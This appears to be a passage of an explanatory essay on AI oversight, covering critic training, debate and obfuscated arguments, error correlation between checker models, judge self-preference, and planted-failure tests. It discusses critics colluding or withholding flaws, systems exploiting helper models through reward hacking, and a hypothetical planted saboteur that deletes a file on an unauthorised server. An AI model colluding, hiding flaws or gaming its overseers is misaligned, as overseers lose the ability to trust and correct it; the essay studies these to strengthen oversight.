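| Objects to every draft | 62.9% | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Objects only to wrong drafts | 72.8% | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Both rewards are highest for a critic that objects only to wrong drafts. But a critic can get 0.66 of a possible 0.73 under the first reward by approving every draft, and 0.18 of a possible 0.20 under the second by objecting to every draft. Learning to tell correct drafts from wrong ones therefore adds little to either reward. In the experiment, each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of draft and worse at judging the other.

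Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages, as WaltzRL does. In the first, the critic earns 1 point if it correctly says whether the draft is right, and nothing otherwise. In the second, its reward is

*R* + β*D*,

where *R* is 1 if the revised answer is correct, *D* is 1 if the critic judged the draft correctly, and β sets the weight of the second part. A further penalty discourages the critic from drifting away from what it learned in the first stage.

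The next table gives results on MATH, a harder collection of mathematics problems, for a system and a critic with 3 billion weights each. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the revised answer.

| Training of the critic | Final answers correct (%) | Critic's verdicts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
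| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Both stages, but no credit for verdicts in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |

The critic's verdicts improved much more than the final answers did. The second stage alone accounted for most of the gain over CTRL, so rewarding correct verdicts may matter more than splitting the training into two stages.

With models of 7 billion weights, the system reached 58.4% using the critic's advice. Training the system itself on the same problems instead reached 49.8%. Taking the most common of 12 answers from that trained system raised this to 56.8%, still below the result with the critic.

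The benefit was smaller when the system was much stronger than its critic. A critic with 7 billion weights raised the accuracy of a system with 72 billion weights from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH problems. On TheoremQA, a collection of university-level questions, it raised the same system's accuracy from 21.4% to 23.5%. Yet only 47% of its verdicts were correct, compared with about 79% if it had called every answer wrong.

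Xi and colleagues needed known correct answers in both training stages to score the critic's verdicts and the revised answers, but the finished critic works without them. News summaries have no single correct version, so the researchers replaced the known answers with scores from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The critic raised the average score from 19.7 to 20.8. But the same model provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so the test would not show whether the critic had learned to exploit the scoring model's errors.

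### Learning from a weaker critic

A critic that could never judge an answer reliably may still help a system. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that the critic only has to suggest a sensible direction, such as a condition to check, because the stronger system can work out the rest.

The first test involved no training. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 43 by itself and 45 after revising its answers in response to a critic with 1.7 billion parameters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was larger on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, where another system's success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

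Some of that gain may have come simply from letting the system revise its answer. The researchers did not test revision without a critique, but they did test bad critiques, choosing, where possible, ones that had led the system to spoil a correct answer. Given 16 attempts at each IFEval task, the system succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks with no critique, 88.0% with bad critiques and 90.9% with useful ones. On a set of difficult science questions, however, bad critiques removed the benefit entirely, so the quality of the critique clearly mattered there.

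The researchers then trained stronger systems on the weaker critics' comments. In each round, the system wrote several answers to each question, the critic commented on them, and the system revised them. A filter kept a comment only if the revised answer was correct and the comment was relevant and useful. Finally, they trained the system to choose the same words without the comment as it would with it, so that it would no longer need the critic.

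On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still close to that at the end of training. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth round, but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Much of this change could be noise, because the science test had only 121 questions. An overseer would also need questions with known answers to tell when to stop training.

The filter depends on knowledge of which revised answers are correct, so a reliable judge has to approve every training example. This weakens the claim that the method works where the overseer cannot judge the system's answers. The experiment does show that the critic need not be that judge, but without a reliable judge, the filter would need another way to detect advice that makes an answer worse.

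### Errors that no critic can locate

All of these methods assume that a critic can point to what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues had already found signs that it sometimes can't. Their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw to a person, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a more fundamental version of the problem. They had tested the debate game of Irving and colleagues with human debaters and judges, and had fixed several weaknesses in the rules. But a dishonest debater could still often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They concluded that they had no solution and that this might be an important limit on debate (also in AI Safety Fundamentals' audio version of the post, *Debate Update*).

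In the standard example, a proposer claims that 91 is prime. If 91 were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 9, so the proposer splits this claim into two: no number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and no number from 6 to 9 does. The critic can reply that 7 divides 91, and the judge can check this.

One can also show that 91 is not prime without finding a factor. Dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by any prime *p* greater than 2 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 cannot be prime.

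Suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can run the remainder test quickly, so the critic knows that the number is not prime. Finding the factors is much harder, and widely used encryption has long depended on that difficulty. The proposer claims that no factor lies in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the critic does not know which. To find the factor by guessing, it would have to pick the correct half about 1,000 times in a row, and its chance of doing so is about 1 in 10^300. The proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, but it can still make the argument.

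The critic in Irving and colleagues' theory has unlimited computing power and would always pick the correct half. A real critic would lose to a proposer no more capable than itself. As AISI describes the problem, a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

The judge cannot avoid this by believing every critic that reports an error somewhere in the argument. If the number were prime, an honest proposer could argue in the same way, and a dishonest critic could claim that one of the ranges contained a factor it could not find. The judge could settle this case with the remainder test, but there may be no such test for an argument about whether a plan is safe.

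Elasky and colleagues did not test this situation directly. A wrong program fails on some input, and once the critic finds that input, the judge can usually check that the program fails on it.

### Giving probabilities instead of choosing a part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the critic's task. The proposer, called the prover, divides its claim into parts as before. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover then selects one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the two agents examine that part in the same way.

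Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one, so it can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the overall claim, because they imply that one of the 1,000 claims is false on average. To show that an estimate is badly wrong, the prover would have to identify the range that contains the factor, and it can't do that either.

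*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes this precise with computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. Two things are computationally indistinguishable if no program with a realistic amount of computing power can tell them apart. The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover cannot find an error in them. The dishonest prover now has to do the hard search that an obfuscated argument used to require of the honest critic.

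*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the method, which guarantees that the rewards favour honesty at equilibrium, even if the two agents have similar computing power. For the method to be useful as well, arguments must be stable, which according to the paper roughly means that a conclusion should not depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities.

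An honest argument can easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. If it treats the steps as independent, its estimate of the chance that they all hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The prover can show that any one estimate is slightly too low, but correcting it hardly changes the overall estimate. An argument resting on several separate lines of evidence would be more stable, since no small error could overturn it.

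Instability does not lead to false answers because, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains, the protocol returns no answer to a question for which the condition fails. The paper acknowledges that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened with a large share of the questions that matter. The method therefore protects the overseer from obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments that look like them may still fail.

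The guarantee also applies to agents that have reached equilibrium, but training may stop well short of it, as it did with Self-RedTeam. The overseer still needs a judge who can decide the smallest parts correctly.

Christiano's first version of the game handled the same difficulty more crudely. If team B insisted that a plan had a terrible fault too subtle to explain, the employer could call a tie and drop the plan. Prover-estimator debate lets the critic express such a doubt in numbers and be rewarded for it, as long as the proposer can't show that the numbers are wrong.

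## Whether the second agent is independent of the first

The second agent may miss a flaw in the first agent's plan if it reasons too much like the first. It may also detect a flaw but not report it if its goals favor the plan going ahead. Better rewards can discourage it from withholding flaws, but they do little if it judges a wrong answer to be correct.

### Critics that want the plan accepted

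To keep team B from going easy on team A, Christiano suggested on Arbital making the rewards large enough to outweigh any interest in the plan and using a new team A after each rejection.

Suppose winning is worth *W* to team B, and seeing the plan go ahead is worth *v*. If team B objects successfully, it gains *W* but loses *v*, and if its objection fails, nothing changes, so it should object whenever *W* is larger than *v*. An employer can easily set *W* high enough when the plan is for a hospital's records system, but no reward is high enough when the plan would let team B set its own rewards from then on.

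This safeguard is weaker if both teams are copies of one model. Copies that each care only about their own reward are still rivals. But if they care about their combined reward, they have no reason to compete, because the total in a zero-sum game is the same whoever wins. Raising the stakes then has no effect, and even a slight shared preference for the plan is enough to determine what they do. Copies may also find it easier to collude, since each can predict the other by working out what it would do in the same position.

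Training reinforces whatever scored well, regardless of what the critic wanted, which makes it different from paying an employee. A critic that exposes some flaws and lets others pass should therefore expose more flaws as training continues. But if it never exposes a certain kind of flaw, training has nothing to reinforce. Once training stops, the overseer depends on the habits the critic learned.

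Replacing team A after its plan is rejected also achieves less if the new team is a copy of the old one. The new copy doesn't remember the rejected plan, but it has the same weights and so probably the same aims. If the copies care about each other's rewards, one can still propose a poor plan to make the next copy's plan look sensible.

Starting a new conversation does prevent a simpler kind of leniency, toward work the model has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten models rated their own work. In a new conversation, they rated a working software patch above a faulty one in 99% of random pairs. The share fell to between 89% and 92% when a model rated a patch in the same conversation where it had just written it. In another test, staying in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed planted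 instructions to write insecure code. Telling a model that it was the author did not by itself cause the leniency, so a copy should be a better critic if it starts with an empty conversation.

### A crowd with a few helpful agents

Christiano considers a larger group in *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, another post on Arbital. He has ten programs, each about as capable as a person. He suspects one or two will be helpful and the rest may be malicious, but he doesn't know which are which.

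Each agent starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on computing power. An agent may propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot, and estimate how much the overseer would pay for thinking it up. Any other agent can challenge the action or the estimate. The two agents then argue, and the overseer decides who is right. If no challenge succeeds, the overseer takes the action and pays the agent that proposed it. If a challenge succeeds, the overseer drops the action and the challenger collects points from the proposer.

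The overseer would have to judge frequent, complicated arguments between very smart agents while spending almost no time on them. Christiano suggests that agents could bet points on what the overseer would conclude after hearing their arguments. The overseer would then only need to look into claims on which the bets differ widely. He guesses that this scheme would work if and only if the arguments themselves work. In that case, malicious agents that interfered would lose points to the helpful ones.

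The scheme needs only one helpful agent, not a majority, because a single agent can challenge everything. But the agents have to differ. If each of ten agents independently has a 20% chance of being helpful, there is an 89% chance that at least one is. If all ten are copies that share the same aims, the chance is only 20%.

The overseer might prefer to use the arguments to learn which agents are helpful and remove the others. Christiano would like to do this but warns that it may be particularly hard, since perhaps no agent is reliably helpful in every situation.

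He calls collusion "a significant concern" when every agent in the crowd wants only points. Suppose ten such agents take turns proposing actions worth 40 points and charge 100 for each. If nobody objects, each agent averages 10 points a round, compared with 4 at honest prices. An agent that challenged one of these prices might win 30 points. But if the others then began to challenge its prices, it would lose 6 points a round, which would cancel the gain in five rounds. A helpful agent would challenge the inflated prices anyway, so having even one matters a lot.

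### How often two checkers miss the same fault

An honest critic is still of little use if it overlooks the same faults as the system. Suppose two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the share that both miss:

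*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each checker misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rate rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, to 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of the faults the first one misses, instead of 90%.

More checkers help less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

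*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which comes to about 2.2 for this panel. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

### Choosing a critic from another developer

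An obvious way to make the critic more independent is to take it from a different model family, meaning a different developer's series of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured error correlations among 15 models on an easier mixture of questions and on a harder set. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The last two columns of the table apply these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10% of faults.

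| Measurement | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both miss, same family (%) | Both miss, different families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Changing families helps a little in every row. In the last row, though, keeping the same family and halving one checker's miss rate to 5% would reduce the joint misses further, to 2.9%. Gorbett and colleagues observed even less benefit from changing families. Both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of fitting the classifiers, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would do better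 to measure a particular pair than to rely on the developers' names.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check their own solutions and those of other models. They measured how much more often the accepted solutions were correct than the solver's solutions overall. This gain was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

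This is closer to a critic's job than Gorbett and colleagues' task of judging a fixed list of claims. Part of the explanation may also be that the newer models had already corrected the errors they could find, leaving little for a second look by the same model to catch. Two of the newer families checked their own work without prompting in 73% and 96% of their answers, compared with 1 to 2% for two older ones.

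Overseers can also choose models that differ from each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. Pairs whose texts shared less structure also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but measuring diversity this way does not require knowing the correct answers.

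### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

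Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so probably little of the trend arises because strong models fail only on the hardest questions, where models tend to pick the same wrong answer.

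Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. Models still failed together in Chen's larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, which included the leading models of mid-2026. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, so some of the 17 may not be real failures.

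Fewer faults can get through even as the checkers' errors become more correlated, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of faults get past both. If each improves until it misses 5%, while the correlation rises to 0.6, 3.1% get past both. However, the second checker then catches 38% of the faults the first one misses, down from 56%.

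Models' errors may be more correlated when they make plans and predictions than when they answer test questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three leading developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Shared mistakes are most harmful when the overseer takes a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Still, a vote discards them all, while in Christiano's crowd the one model that was right could challenge the others and try to convince the overseer.

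### Judges that favour similar models

A judge from the same model family as the system it checks may also be too generous to it. After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

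A judge can overrate answers from a similar model without any favouritism because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Familiar wording also matters. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare the same answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of that family than from the other judges, and adjusting for how predictable the judge found each text reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

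Hiding who wrote an answer is unlikely to do much to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing who had written the answers slightly reduced this bias.

The effect is not universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of the three model families it tested. In the child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026), judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family, but not enough to change the models' overall order. A few points of leniency may matter little in a ranking but could matter more in training, where the system receives the undeserved reward repeatedly.

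### The case for a similar critic

A copy of the first agent comes closest to Christiano's ideal of a critic that knows everything team A knows. If the first agent has hidden a trap in a plan, a copy with access to the first agent's internal activity is well placed to recognise it, while a model from another developer may be unable to interpret that activity.

Copies of a model can also catch each other's honest mistakes, as they did in the successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues. But a copy will probably miss a mistake that comes from a false belief they both learned in training.

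A different model has an advantage there because it may have information that the system lacks. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two made different mistakes. This relationship was considerably weaker, but still present, after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

The choice of second agent thus depends on whether the overseer worries more about deliberate traps or honest mistakes. A copy of the first agent knows more about a deliberate trap but is also more likely to share the motive for setting it, while an unrelated agent is more likely to spot an honest mistake. An overseer who can use two critics has good reason to choose one of each and reward them separately.

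### Training against a helper

A critic that starts out independent may not stay independent. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning a main AI system depend on helper models, and that the main system will learn to exploit them. If the main system is rewarded based on the helper's verdict, this exploitation is a form of reward hacking and requires no intent to deceive.

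Suppose a helper catches 900 of a system's 1,000 faults, and training then removes 95% of the faults it catches but none of the 100 it misses. The system now has only 145 faults, but the helper misses 69% of them, up from 10%. A measurement of the helper's reliability from before training would be badly out of date.

FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for debate and for training on a model of human preferences. It rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only test the finished system, since their results do not directly shape the system. Some optimization pressure remains if the overseer uses those results to decide when to stop a training run or which settings to try next.

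These ratings are subjective, and much of the evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers, language models and Go programs, not from helpers in use. But the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to write in its judge's voice, shows that such exploitation does happen. An overseer can counter it by having people correct the helper's mistakes and retraining the helper as the system changes. FAR.AI accepts that this can help, but warns that the system may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too.

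### Planting failures to test the oversight

An overseer can test how easy its oversight is to fool by planting failures and checking whether they get through. The test covers the whole process, including the critic, the judge and any people who review their work.

Suppose the overseer worries that a system could hide a security hole in code for a data centre. A test team trains a version of the system to write code that looks good to the reviewers but deletes a particular harmless file on a server it has no permission to use. The reviewers don't know which code does this. If they approve that code, the missing file proves them wrong. The test is informative only if deleting the file is about as hard as real sabotage, which it probably is here, since the hard part of both is gaining access to the server.

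To test oversight of political forecasts, the team can use past events, whose outcomes are known, and show the reviewers only what people knew at the time. If nobody knows the right answer, the team can try to train two versions of the system to win approval for contradictory answers. If both succeed, the process has accepted at least one wrong answer. Failing to produce such a pair is weaker evidence that the oversight works, because the process might push every version towards the same mistake.

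Gorbett and colleagues apply a similar idea to shared errors. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those 6 but can't distinguish the other 4 from pairs that both models judged correctly. A model trained to be consistent would rarely accept both claims, however many errors it shared with its partner.

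The planted faults should also resemble the errors the system itself makes. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on bugs people had inserted, but a critic that catches those may still miss the mistakes it would have made itself. Khullar and colleagues similarly warn that models that looked reliable when rating other authors' work could be more lenient towards work they had just produced.

Testing for collusion is harder because the test team has to control the critic as well as the system. The team would try to train a pair that scores about as well as the normal pair but lets the planted failure through. If the team succeeds, the overseer knows that the rewards do not rule out collusion. If it doesn't, the rewards may be sound, or the team may not have trained the pair well enough.
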